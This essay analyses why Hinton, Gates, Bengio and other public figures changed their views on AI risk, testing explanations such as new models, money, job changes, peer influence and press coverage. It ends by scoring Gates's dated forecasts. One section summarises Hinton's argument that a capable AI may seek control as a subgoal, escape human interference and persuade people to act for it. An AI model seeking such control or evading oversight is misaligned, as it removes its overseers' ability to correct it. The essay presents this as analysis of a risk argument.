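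Suppose two copies of a network each have the same connection, with a strength of 0.50. Training one copy on French novels would raise the strength to 0.54, while training the other on chemistry papers would raise it to 0.52. Averaging sets it to 0.53 in both copies, and every other connection is averaged the same way. This works only because each connection serves the same function in both copies. Hinton said in a 2023 radio interview published by WNYC Studios that learning the connection strengths in someone else's brain would do you no good.

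Digital copies of an AI model can share what they learn far faster than people can. Hinton estimates in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections each exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. People have to use language. If speech carried 50 bits a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, passing on a trillion bits would take more than 600 years of nonstop talking.

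Hinton also compares the number of connections in brains and models. Fortune (2023) reports that the human brain has about 100 trillion and quotes his figure of 500 billion to a trillion for the technology behind ChatGPT, so the brain has 100 to 200 times as many. Yet he said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, excerpted by Digital Scholarship, he inferred that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

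The numbers for connections are reasonable estimates, but the number for knowledge is imprecise, and nobody had measured it. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton told a conference in the same week of May 2023 that models know a thousand times as much as a person. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, quotes him as saying in February 2024 that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more".

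Hinton's inference is also open to challenge. A language model trains on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so some of its extra knowledge comes from more data rather than a better way of learning. It is also odd to compare the model with one person, because people pool what they know through books, schools and specialised jobs. A fairer comparison for a model trained on a large part of the internet might be a university with a good library. Hinton's point about speed would still hold, since a university takes years to train a chemist.

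#### A joke about Fox News

Language models' abilities also impressed Hinton. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, recounts that when Fox News asked Hinton for an interview, he composed the reply: "Fox News is an oxy moron." He then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", and was astonished when ChatGPT then suggested that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

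One joke is weak evidence. Calling Fox News an oxymoron is an old jibe that could have been in ChatGPT's training text, though the reading based on the space is harder to explain that way.

Sceptics told Rothman that people learn by living in the world, while neural networks process writing about a world they don't really inhabit. Others call language models glorified autocomplete, because their makers train them to predict the next word. Hinton replied that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what the text says, so training a model to predict forces it to understand. His reply is persuasive about the best possible predictor, but it doesn't establish how much a particular model understands, since a mediocre one could make its predictions from shallower patterns.

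The Decoder (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the claims made for AI, shared LeCun's view that human-level AI would need a fundamentally different design. Newer models have weakened the case for that view.

#### Does the timing fit?

The copying argument alone cannot explain why Hinton changed his mind. Engineers could already copy digital networks in 2007, when he gave his lecture at Google, and in 2015, when he expected AI no sooner than 2070, so something else must have changed around 2022.

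Hinton says he had been wrong about brains. CEOInterviews quotes him as saying he had always believed that making digital AI work more like the brain would make it smarter, until he "suddenly realized" that digital AI had something much better. The ability to share weights was only a convenience if the brain learned better, but it became a decisive advantage once language models seemed to learn so much with so few connections.

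This fits the dates fairly well. Gardels links Hinton's "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4, but Hinton had described his shorter timeline in an interview two weeks before that release, so earlier language models are a more likely cause.

The explanation is weaker on the other two questions. Hinton had not said beforehand what would change his mind. Bengio came closer to doing so in 2016, when he described a test of language understanding. Experts who saw the same models also disagreed, since Bengio changed his mind and LeCun did not.

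Hinton's sudden emphasis on extinction in spring 2023 makes his beliefs seem to have changed more than they did. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

### Why almost any goal makes control useful

Knowing a thousand times more than a person does not by itself make a machine dangerous. Hinton also needs an argument for why it would try to take over, and he gave the fullest version in the radio interview.

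The core of Hinton's argument, which he made in May 2023, is that more control helps with almost any task, so a capable AI may seek control as a subgoal, just as someone who wants to fly to the United States first has to get to an airport. The AI may then conclude that it could do its job better if people stopped interfering. Hinton thought cutting such a system off from the outside world would not help, because it could persuade people to act for it.

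In the Edinburgh interview he added a second route. He said anyone who builds a robot has to give it some sense of self-preservation so that it does not damage itself, and he called this the beginning of a "slippery path" to desires of its own.

The argument about control was not new in 2023. Bostrom had made much the same case in *Superintelligence*, and Hinton had talked with him about the future of AI in 2015, so the argument cannot explain why Hinton changed his mind when he did. Rothman, who also spoke in the radio programme, said that Hinton had once thought AI like today's was perhaps 100 years away and saw no reason to worry yet. Hinton already knew the argument, and it became urgent when his timeline shortened.

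LeCun argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. Hinton has a good reply, because in his account the AI seeks control as a means to some other goal and needs no such urge. LeCun also argues that engineers will be able to make machines do what people want, and Hinton's reply to this is weaker. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system that never wants control, which is true but does not show that nobody will find out. He told his Edinburgh interviewers that success was improbable "but maybe possible". The two men disagree mostly about how hard this engineering problem will be to solve.

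Competition between AI systems could further weaken LeCun's argument. According to Gardels, Hinton argued in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024 that if superintelligent systems compete, those that grab the most resources will win. That would be a kind of evolution. But the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports him as saying that digital intelligence does not evolve, which should make it less prone to religion and wars. He may have meant that AI has not evolved so far but could start to if many rival systems compete for the same computers.

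"Almost any goal" also includes goals that differ widely in how much control would help. An AI told to make as much money as possible would benefit from more control, but an AI told to translate one page would gain little by taking over a data centre first. The argument is strongest for systems with open-ended goals and plenty of time to pursue them.

### When a run of revisions is suspicious

Another way to test a change of mind does not depend on the reasons people give. A forecaster who uses evidence well has already allowed for everything they expect to learn. If they expect next year's news to make them more worried on balance, they should be more worried now. So the average of the estimates they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the estimate they hold today.

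*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of getting two heads is 25%. A head raises it to 50% and a tail lowers it to zero. The two results are equally likely and the average of the new estimates is 25%, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on which way the estimate will move.

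The two economists then measure how much a forecaster's beliefs move by squaring each change and adding up the squares:

| Tosses | Estimated chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, then 50%, then 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, then 50%, then 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, then 0%, then 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, then 0%, then 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. Uncertainty here is the chance that something happens multiplied by the chance that it doesn't, which at the start is 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875. The two always match on average for someone who updates correctly. A forecaster who keeps moving more than this is probably overreacting to news, and one who keeps moving less is probably underreacting.

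Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that they revised their forecasts about 20% too much on average. AI timelines that get shorter with every revision suggest the opposite mistake, because someone who underreacts to each piece of news will have to revise again in the same direction later. The same person can make both mistakes. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

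#### Why the direction can sometimes be predictable

The rule requires only that a forecaster's expected moves up and down balance on average, so a forecaster can expect many small moves one way and a few large moves the other. People often overstate the rule as requiring that both directions always be equally likely, a mistake the philosopher Joe Carlsmith corrected in a May 2023 essay on predictable changes of mind about AI.

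Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their overall estimate of catastrophe is 8%. There is an 80% chance that AGI arrives and the estimate rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and the estimate falls to zero. This person is rational even though they will probably become more worried.

Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate of the risk from AI will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but fully expects to put it at 10% after seeing the next few models should raise the estimate today.

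Some philosophers reject even the basic rule. Kevin Dorst of MIT argues that it can be rational to predict which way your beliefs will change, particularly in politics. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view.

### Gates's surprises and Hinton's jump

Gates has reported surprise at AI's progress in 2022, 2025 and 2026, each time because it was faster than he had expected. *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises' even him* (Coacci, 2025) covers the 2025 surprise. If each surprise had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all three being on the fast side would be one in eight. That is suggestive but far from proof, especially since people are more likely to give interviews about astonishing progress than about a product that arrived late.

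The stronger sign of underreaction is that Gates was shocked by rapid progress he had predicted himself. In March 2023 he wrote that developers would largely fix the models' mistakes in less than two years, and that whatever limitations AI had would be gone "before we know it". Carlsmith had also expected language models to improve quickly, yet he says part of him was surprised when he first used the new ones. He advises imagining the better models in advance and worrying about them now.

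The passage of time alone can explain part of Gates's growing urgency. In 2023 he wrote that questions about strong AI would "get more pressing with time". A danger expected in 2050 is three years closer in 2026 than it was in 2023, even if the forecast has not changed.

Hinton's predicted dates shifted in one jump of at least 27 years between 2015 and 2023, rather than steadily. They barely moved after that, though in November 2026 he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

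The movement test cannot show that Hinton was irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values, such as expected dates, if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Testing Hinton's probabilities cannot show it either. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a movement of only 0.01, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.09, and a single series of such small changes can never fail the test.

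The size of his jump is more revealing, because a forecaster who had adjusted gradually from 2015 would not have needed to move so far at once. In May 2023, Hinton told people to compare AI with what it had been five years earlier and project the difference forwards, according to The Decoder. He could have done a similar exercise before 2022. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 at the latest, researchers had published scaling laws showing that networks improve in a regular way as developers add computing power and data.

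Hinton therefore probably underreacted for several years and then caught up. The record between 2015 and 2023 is too sparse to be sure, since he may have been revising his views gradually without saying so publicly. Some of his revisions since then have been towards optimism. According to an undated interview summary on CEOInterviews, he was slightly optimistic both about AI that cares about people and about AI that answers questions but does not act.

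## Testing for money, position, peers and press coverage

The new models explain why Gates and Hinton came to expect more from AI, but not everything the two men said or when they said it. Some rival explanations have little to do with the technology. People who warn about AI may stand to profit from doing so, or may have left a job that kept them quiet. Friends and colleagues may have persuaded them, or reporters may have made a small change of view look like a reversal. Each explanation can be tested against what these people said and did.

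### Who gains from a warning

In a September 2026 interview with CBS News, Jensen Huang said that AI leaders who talk about the end of the world must have ulterior reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He saw a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and said it made no sense to him that these particular people were spreading fear. But he also said, "I don't know what their motives are," so he had no evidence of a motive. He inferred one because he found the warnings senseless, and that inference holds only if the warnings are clearly false.

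Huang made one specific accusation, that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". This poorly describes the legislation Amodei outlined in November, because everything he proposed would be new law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the main points: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or release. The accusation fits his September plan slightly better, because rival companies that agree to limit their progress could break competition law, and Amodei wanted the government to help with such legal obstacles.

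David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is easier to test, because he explained how it would work. He called the costs of Amodei's plan "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If complying with the rules cost, say, $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would pay half. VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) makes the commercial version of Sacks's case, arguing that Anthropic must keep its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

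A company seeking regulatory capture would ask for rules that hurt its smaller rivals and resist rules that hurt itself. Compulsory audits fit that pattern. The 60- to 90-day wait fits less well because it would mostly affect the few companies with the strongest models, although a wait that applied to all of them could also help the leader stay ahead. Altman's record fits worst, because the approval requirement he opposed before the Senate in 2025 is the kind of barrier that would keep start-ups out.

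The strategy would also need a friendly government. Trump rejected calls for more AI regulation in September 2026, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington. If the warnings were meant to win favours there, they were working badly.

People can worry about regulatory capture without dismissing the danger of AI. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution. On this view, the companies' interests are a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but AI still needs rules.

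#### Warnings as advertising

Another version of the charge is that warnings are advertisements, because a product that could kill everyone must be impressive. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) is a recent example, but the idea is older. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) credits Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, with the term "criti-hype", which he introduced in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. A critic can add to the hype this way while being sincere and having nothing to sell.

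Critics of the 2023 pause letter made both complaints. The letter had cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who responded that the letter contained "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that promotes ethical AI. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* objected that the letter took OpenAI's claims about its models at face value, an example of what Vinsel calls criti-hype.

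Others went further and alleged self-interest. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell says the letter promotes a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation is one of FLI's major donors, according to the article. After the extinction statement came out in May, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

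*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the ways critics think companies benefit from talk of extinction. Such talk may attract investors, draw attention away from copyright and surveillance, and let companies appear to welcome regulation while their ordinary products escape it. The paper adds that academics and campaigners can serve those interests without meaning to.

The claim that the powerful systems were imaginary now looks wrong. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also argued that existing harms deserve attention first, and the existence of powerful systems doesn't refute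 that.

If fear sold AI, it would also sell chips, and Huang would have a good reason to spread it, but he does the opposite. Gates's account of the industry also contradicts the advertising theory. He told GeekWire that insiders who admit the risks are told, "you're hurting our PR while we're trying to raise trillions of dollars". He gave The New York Times a differently worded version, so the quotation is probably his summary of several conversations, and he named nobody. Still, if companies thought warnings attracted investors, colleagues would have no reason to discourage them.

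The best evidence for the advertising theory is a July 2026 Anthropic commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. At least one company evidently thought that talking about danger in public would not hurt its image. But Anthropic may have meant the commercial to promote its carefulness more than the power of its product.

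#### Comparing the stakes

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories "clearly false". He argues that the leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that self-interest did not create the fear, but much weaker evidence about how a particular company uses it, since a company can benefit from a fear its leaders sincerely hold.

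| Speaker | What is at stake | Does it explain the stance? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Rules could keep out rivals, but a slowdown would cost sales | Not the fear, which he published ten months before co-founding OpenAI; perhaps some changes of remedy |
| Musk | Founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic | Not the fear, which he voiced more than eight years before founding xAI |
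| Huang | Sells the chips that a slowdown would make less necessary | It fits, though he could still be right |
| Gates | Technology investments | No; he would tax the industry and might support slowing it down |
| Bengio | Launched a non-profit that receives government money to build safer AI | It fits now, but he changed his mind two years before the launch |
| Hinton | No employer in the industry since 2023 | No |
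| Hofstadter | No known business interest | No |

Gates is slightly less independent than he appears. He told The New York Times that he is no longer driven by the incentives of running a company, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. But his essay acknowledges deep financial ties to the technology industry, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026), and he says the profits will go to his foundation. His ties to the industry would give him a reason to play down the danger, so they make his warning slightly more credible.

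Musk's case is similar but weaker. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) points out that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone claimed he was warning about AI to win a commercial race. The gift suggests that he was sincere at the time, but it doesn't rule out other motives after he founded xAI.

Actions that go against someone's interests are better evidence of sincerity than words. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. The delay probably put the company at some disadvantage, and no law required it. But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

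Money therefore explains people's policy proposals better than their fears. Most of the people with AI businesses who warn about the danger were afraid before they had a business to protect, but their views on licensing, approval and pauses have changed with their circumstances. The same test applies to people who play down the danger, and Huang's position aligns most closely with his company's sales.

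### Leaving a job, growing old, getting rich

If a job keeps people quiet, their private views should be more pessimistic than their public ones, and the two should converge when they leave the job. To test this, a reader needs to compare the later warning with an earlier remark made to a small audience or in an unguarded moment. If they match, the person mostly gained the freedom or willingness to speak; otherwise, the person's belief probably changed.

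Hofstadter passes this test most clearly. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was terrified, nine years before he said anything similar in public. But he was a university professor throughout, so no technology company was stopping him from speaking out. He probably kept quiet because he thought the danger was far away.

Hinton fits the theory only in part. Leaving Google led him to speak about the danger much more often and more bluntly in the weeks that followed. But he was still working there when he made his gloomy remarks to Bostrom in 2015, and when he gave CBS his shorter timeline in March 2023.

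The theory fits Gates less well. He was on Microsoft's board when he said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence. He left the board in 2020 and three years later published *The Age of AI has Begun*, his most enthusiastic essay. He didn't turn gloomy until six years after leaving, which is a long delay if his board seat had been holding him back.

The release of Jeffrey Epstein's emails early in 2026 may explain why Gates published his essay in August instead of April. The release drew new attention to his contacts with Epstein, and he withdrew from an AI conference in February. In June he answered questions from a House committee for nearly six hours. GeekWire notes that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing. The New York Times said he seemed readier to return to public life after the hearing, and a sceptic could see the essay as an attempt to change the subject. But that can't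 explain why he was worried about AI, since his January letter had already warned of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

People who still work in the industry provide some support for the theory. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it a "coming out" and said many people in the field had concerns they expressed only in private. Gates said much the same in 2026. VandeHei and Allen relay a report by their colleague Madison Mills that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Outsiders can't count people who speak anonymously, but Amodei confirmed some of Mills's reporting in his November essay.

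Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all publicly called for a slower pace while still in their jobs, less than three weeks after Gates complained that few technology executives would admit their fears. Either the pressure to keep quiet was weaker than he thought, or it no longer kept the others quiet once one of them spoke.

Age and wealth explain even less. Gates joked to GeekWire that in his thirties he had thought people in their fifties and sixties "didn't understand anything", and said it was "kind of bizarre" to be delivering such a message at 70. But Kurzweil is seven years older and has kept both his predicted dates and his optimism. Huang and Musk are both extremely rich and disagree about how dangerous AI is, though wealth does make it easier to ignore what investors think.

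### Who persuaded whom

Bostrom's influence on Musk is easy to trace, because Musk's 2014 tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons also recommended *Superintelligence*. Gates recommended the book too, at a forum in China in March 2015. He had already said that January that he was concerned, so the recommendation shows that he agreed with Bostrom but not that Bostrom persuaded him.

Money and institutions then helped spread the ideas. Musk's donation paid for safety research, and his foundation supported the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter eight years later. Wozniak is the clearest case of peer influence among these technologists. He signed the letter because people he trusted were signing it, though they influenced his decision to sign more than his beliefs.

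Public lists of names can spread a view among people who already partly hold it. Hendrycks said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Someone who believes that may stay quiet because speaking up could make them look eccentric. Each well-known signatory reduces that risk for the next person. The same thing may have happened in September 2026, when Amodei's rivals quickly endorsed his call for a slowdown.

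It is less clear who influenced Hinton. His former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and became co-leader of its team on controlling superintelligence, but OpenAI announced that team in July 2023, after Hinton had gone public. Hinton attributes his change of view to his own comparison of brains and digital computers. His influence on others is better documented, since Bengio cites his Cambridge talk and Musk adopted his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

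But hearing the argument was rarely enough. Hinton talked with Bostrom in 2015 and Bengio read Russell in 2019, years before either man changed his position, and LeCun has debated Bengio many times without changing his. If peer pressure were the main cause, Hinton and Bengio should have changed sooner, and LeCun should have changed by now.

#### Why Bengio looked away

In his August 2023 essay, Bengio describes what the delay was like for him. He had worked on AI since 1986 and for most of that time had thought of it as pure science, "mostly detached from society". He had helped produce a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal and led an international working group on the subject, but he writes that it never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous. After reading Russell, he says, he still felt good about his work while "looking the other way" on catastrophic risks.

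He attributes this to self-image, since most people want to believe that they are good and that their work helps others. Accepting the argument about AI would have meant asking whether his career had contributed to something terrible, so he took comfort in replies such as that human-level AI was far away and that AI would do a lot of good first. He told Time that the realisation was like learning that you had been building a bomb. He also writes that he thinks constantly about his grandchild, then 20 months old, and that on some days he wishes he could brush these thoughts away.

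On this account, the people who built AI will be slow to accept that it is dangerous, which fits Bengio and would also fit LeCun. But the account is almost too easy to apply, because anyone who disagrees with a warning can be accused of protecting their self-image. The same motive can also work in reverse, since a scientist who has publicly renounced his earlier view would be embarrassed to decide later that he had overreacted. Bengio partly anticipates this by including himself among the people who should examine the emotions behind their certainty. He wrote the essay after he had changed his mind, so his memory of his earlier thinking may be unreliable. The essay is still useful evidence, because a person inventing a flattering story would probably not admit to having understood the argument for four years and ignored it.

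Bengio draws a lesson from the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what caution required. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Even if they had agreed on the probability, Fermi could have sounded like a sceptic and Szilard like an alarmist.

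### What the newspapers keep and leave out

News sites published far more warnings about AI after ChatGPT's release, partly because they published far more articles about AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share that used the language of danger also rose, but only from 37.7% to 44.8%. That works out at about 50 such articles a month before the release and 377 after it. If the share had stayed the same, there would still have been about 317 a month after the release.

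The tone also changed. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people separately classify 400 sentences containing danger-related language, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The increase came mostly from specific problems such as fraud, and partly from vague, unexplained threats. Language about warning became up to three times as common. The study leaves out sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times, and can't show that ChatGPT caused the changes.

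Extinction was still a minor subject in news coverage of AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to list the harms the articles described. Harms to society ranked first of six categories and existential risks fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. This ranking fits poorly with the argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that fears of extinction are "wishful worries" that overshadow urgent problems. Extinction may have taken some space from other subjects, but it did not dominate the coverage.

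Reporters also return to the same few people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the ten most quoted AI scholars received 70% of the media space given to such experts in Britain and the United States over 30 years. Another study they cite found that Cade Metz, who broke the news of Hinton's resignation, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets, or about one in 15. Three business publications, *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, account for nearly a quarter of the US articles about AI's harms counted by *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). A famous founder who changes his mind suits this kind of coverage much better than one who repeats what he said ten years ago.

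The reports on Gates's essay of 26 August 2026 show the effect. ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026) opens by contrasting the pioneer of the personal computer with a man "hitting the panic button". GeekWire describes his five decades of impatience for the future, then calls his deep concern now a "surprise twist". GeekWire, the New York Times interview and the Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by TechCentral.ie all omit that Gates said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence, although GeekWire does recall the robot tax he proposed nine years earlier.

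Gates encouraged this version himself. He told The New York Times that the irony of an "innovation lover" who is now scared might make the message "even more poignant". He also told GeekWire that losing control of AI had once seemed a distant problem, which hints at his earlier concern, but only a reader who knew about 2015 would notice.

The AFP report also left out his new openness to a slowdown, though ABC News quotes his sentence about it in full. AFP reported instead that there was no plan to ease the entry into the AI era and that he would likely support one if it existed, which is a much weaker statement.

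## Scoring dated forecasts, with Gates's as the worked example

A dated forecast eventually comes true or fails, whatever its author stood to gain, whereas arguments about the author's motives can go on indefinitely. Gates is a good example because he has made more than 20 dated claims about AI and robots since 1995, and over half of those dates have passed. His record also shows how much a score depends on the scorer's choices.

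The procedure has six steps:

1. List every dated forecast the person has made, not only the famous ones.
2. Give each forecast a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether it came true.
3. Turn the speaker's words into a probability. Few people state one, so try a range and show how the result changes.
4. Score each probability against what happened.
5. Compare the result with a simple baseline, such as always saying 50%.
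6. Separate misses of timing, where the change came late, from misses of direction, where events went the other way.

A full list of Gates's forecasts matters because a writer who picks only some of them can make him seem either very good or very bad at forecasting. His 2015 forecasts about computer vision and speech look prescient, but his 1990s forecasts about speech look naive.

The scorer should ideally set the criterion before anyone knows the outcome. It is too late to do that for a forecast made in 1997, so the best substitute is to apply both a looser criterion and a stricter one, and report whether the verdict changes.

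Some of Gates's statements don't belong on the list. In August 2026 he told Fried that the risks in cybersecurity, biology, human relationships and control of AI were "all like flashing either yellow or red", but that statement describes the present. His estimate for OpenAI's biology exam doesn't belong either, because he reported it only afterwards.

### The Brier and logarithmic rules

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

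Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each, and o is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. The sign Σ means "add up over all the forecasts". Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score uses q, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. That is p if the forecast came true and 1 − p if it didn't:

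Logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(q)

Lower scores are also better under the logarithmic rule. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 when right and 1.61 when wrong, and always saying 50% earns 0.69. The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98, about one and a half times the score for a wrong 80%. Its logarithmic score is 4.61, nearly three times that for a wrong 80%. Anyone who claims certainty and is wrong even once has an infinite logarithmic score.

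Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 60% likely. If they say 60%, they can expect a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If they say 80% to sound more impressive, they can expect 0.28.

### Speech recognition, forecast three times

In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, in a passage reproduced by Elon University, Gates wrote that computers would be able to decipher an arbitrary spoken sentence within ten years. Whether he was right depends on what "decipher" means. Dictation programs could write down ordinary sentences well before 2005, though with mistakes. But the passage is about holding a conversation with a machine, which requires understanding. The forecast missed, because Gates still described understanding words in context as an unmet challenge in his 2007 robot article.

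In October 1997 Gates said speech would work well enough within ten years to become "a standard part of the interface", as quoted in Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008). In February 2008, four months after the deadline, he told students at Carnegie Mellon University that people still interacted with software "overwhelmingly" through the keyboard and mouse. A generous scorer could give him some credit because Microsoft built speech recognition into Windows Vista, which went on sale in January 2007, but few people used it.

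In the same talk, *College Tour*, Gates (2008) made another forecast with a shorter deadline. He expected "more searches done through speech than through the keyboard five years from now", or by February 2013. This forecast is easy to judge because in 2016, three years after the deadline, Google's chief executive said speech made up only about a fifth of searches in the company's mobile app.

Gates acknowledged in the talk that his field had been too optimistic, joking that computer scientists had missed the date for speech recognition by only "a couple of decades or so". Techdirt argued that accuracy wasn't the main obstacle, because an office where everyone talks to a computer would be unbearably noisy. A forecast about what people will use can fail even when the technology works, so scorers should judge it separately from forecasts about what machines can do.

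He also told the students that computers built into every desk, wall and table were "very achievable in the next four or five years". That forecast can't be scored, because something can be achievable and still not happen.

### The robot figures Gates quoted

Gates's 2007 article gives three dated figures for personal robots, all from other organizations. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, expected people to install another seven million by 2008. A South Korean ministry hoped to put one in every home by 2013. The Japanese Robot Association predicted an industry worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion. These shouldn't count towards Gates's own score, but he chose them to support his case. In Scientific American's *CES Special* (January 2008), he said that he "wouldn't change a thing in the article".

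#### Seven million robots by 2008

The seven million comes from a joint survey by the International Federation of Robotics and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) divides it into household robots, such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, and entertainment robots, mostly toys. The federation's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) gives the totals sold by the end of 2008. (One of its headings gives the year as 2009, but the chart below it gives 2008.) Subtracting the sales up to 2004 gives the number of robots sold between then and the end of 2008.

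| Type | Sold by end of 2004 | Forecast for 2005 to 2008 | Sold from 2005 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 1.2 million | 4.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Entertainment | 0.9 million | 2.5 million | 1.9 million |
| Total | 2.1 million | 7 million | 5.1 million |

The forecast was right about the direction but too high by nearly two million robots. A scorer could easily mistake it for a success by comparing the forecast of seven million with the running total at the end of 2008, which was 7.2 million but included 2.1 million robots sold before the forecast period began.

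A *Scientific American* blog post about Gates's article made a similar mistake. It said that 8.7 million personal robots were sold in 2009 alone and treated this as a sign that his vision was close, but 8.7 million was the total sold by the end of 2009.

For household robots, assuming no growth gives a slightly better forecast than the experts did. People installed about 550,000 in 2004, and the same number each year would make 2.2 million over the next four years, which is one million too low. The survey's forecast was 1.3 million too high. Neither is very accurate, and UNECE warned that its sales figures were probably far too low because many companies had not reported theirs.

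#### A robot in every South Korean home

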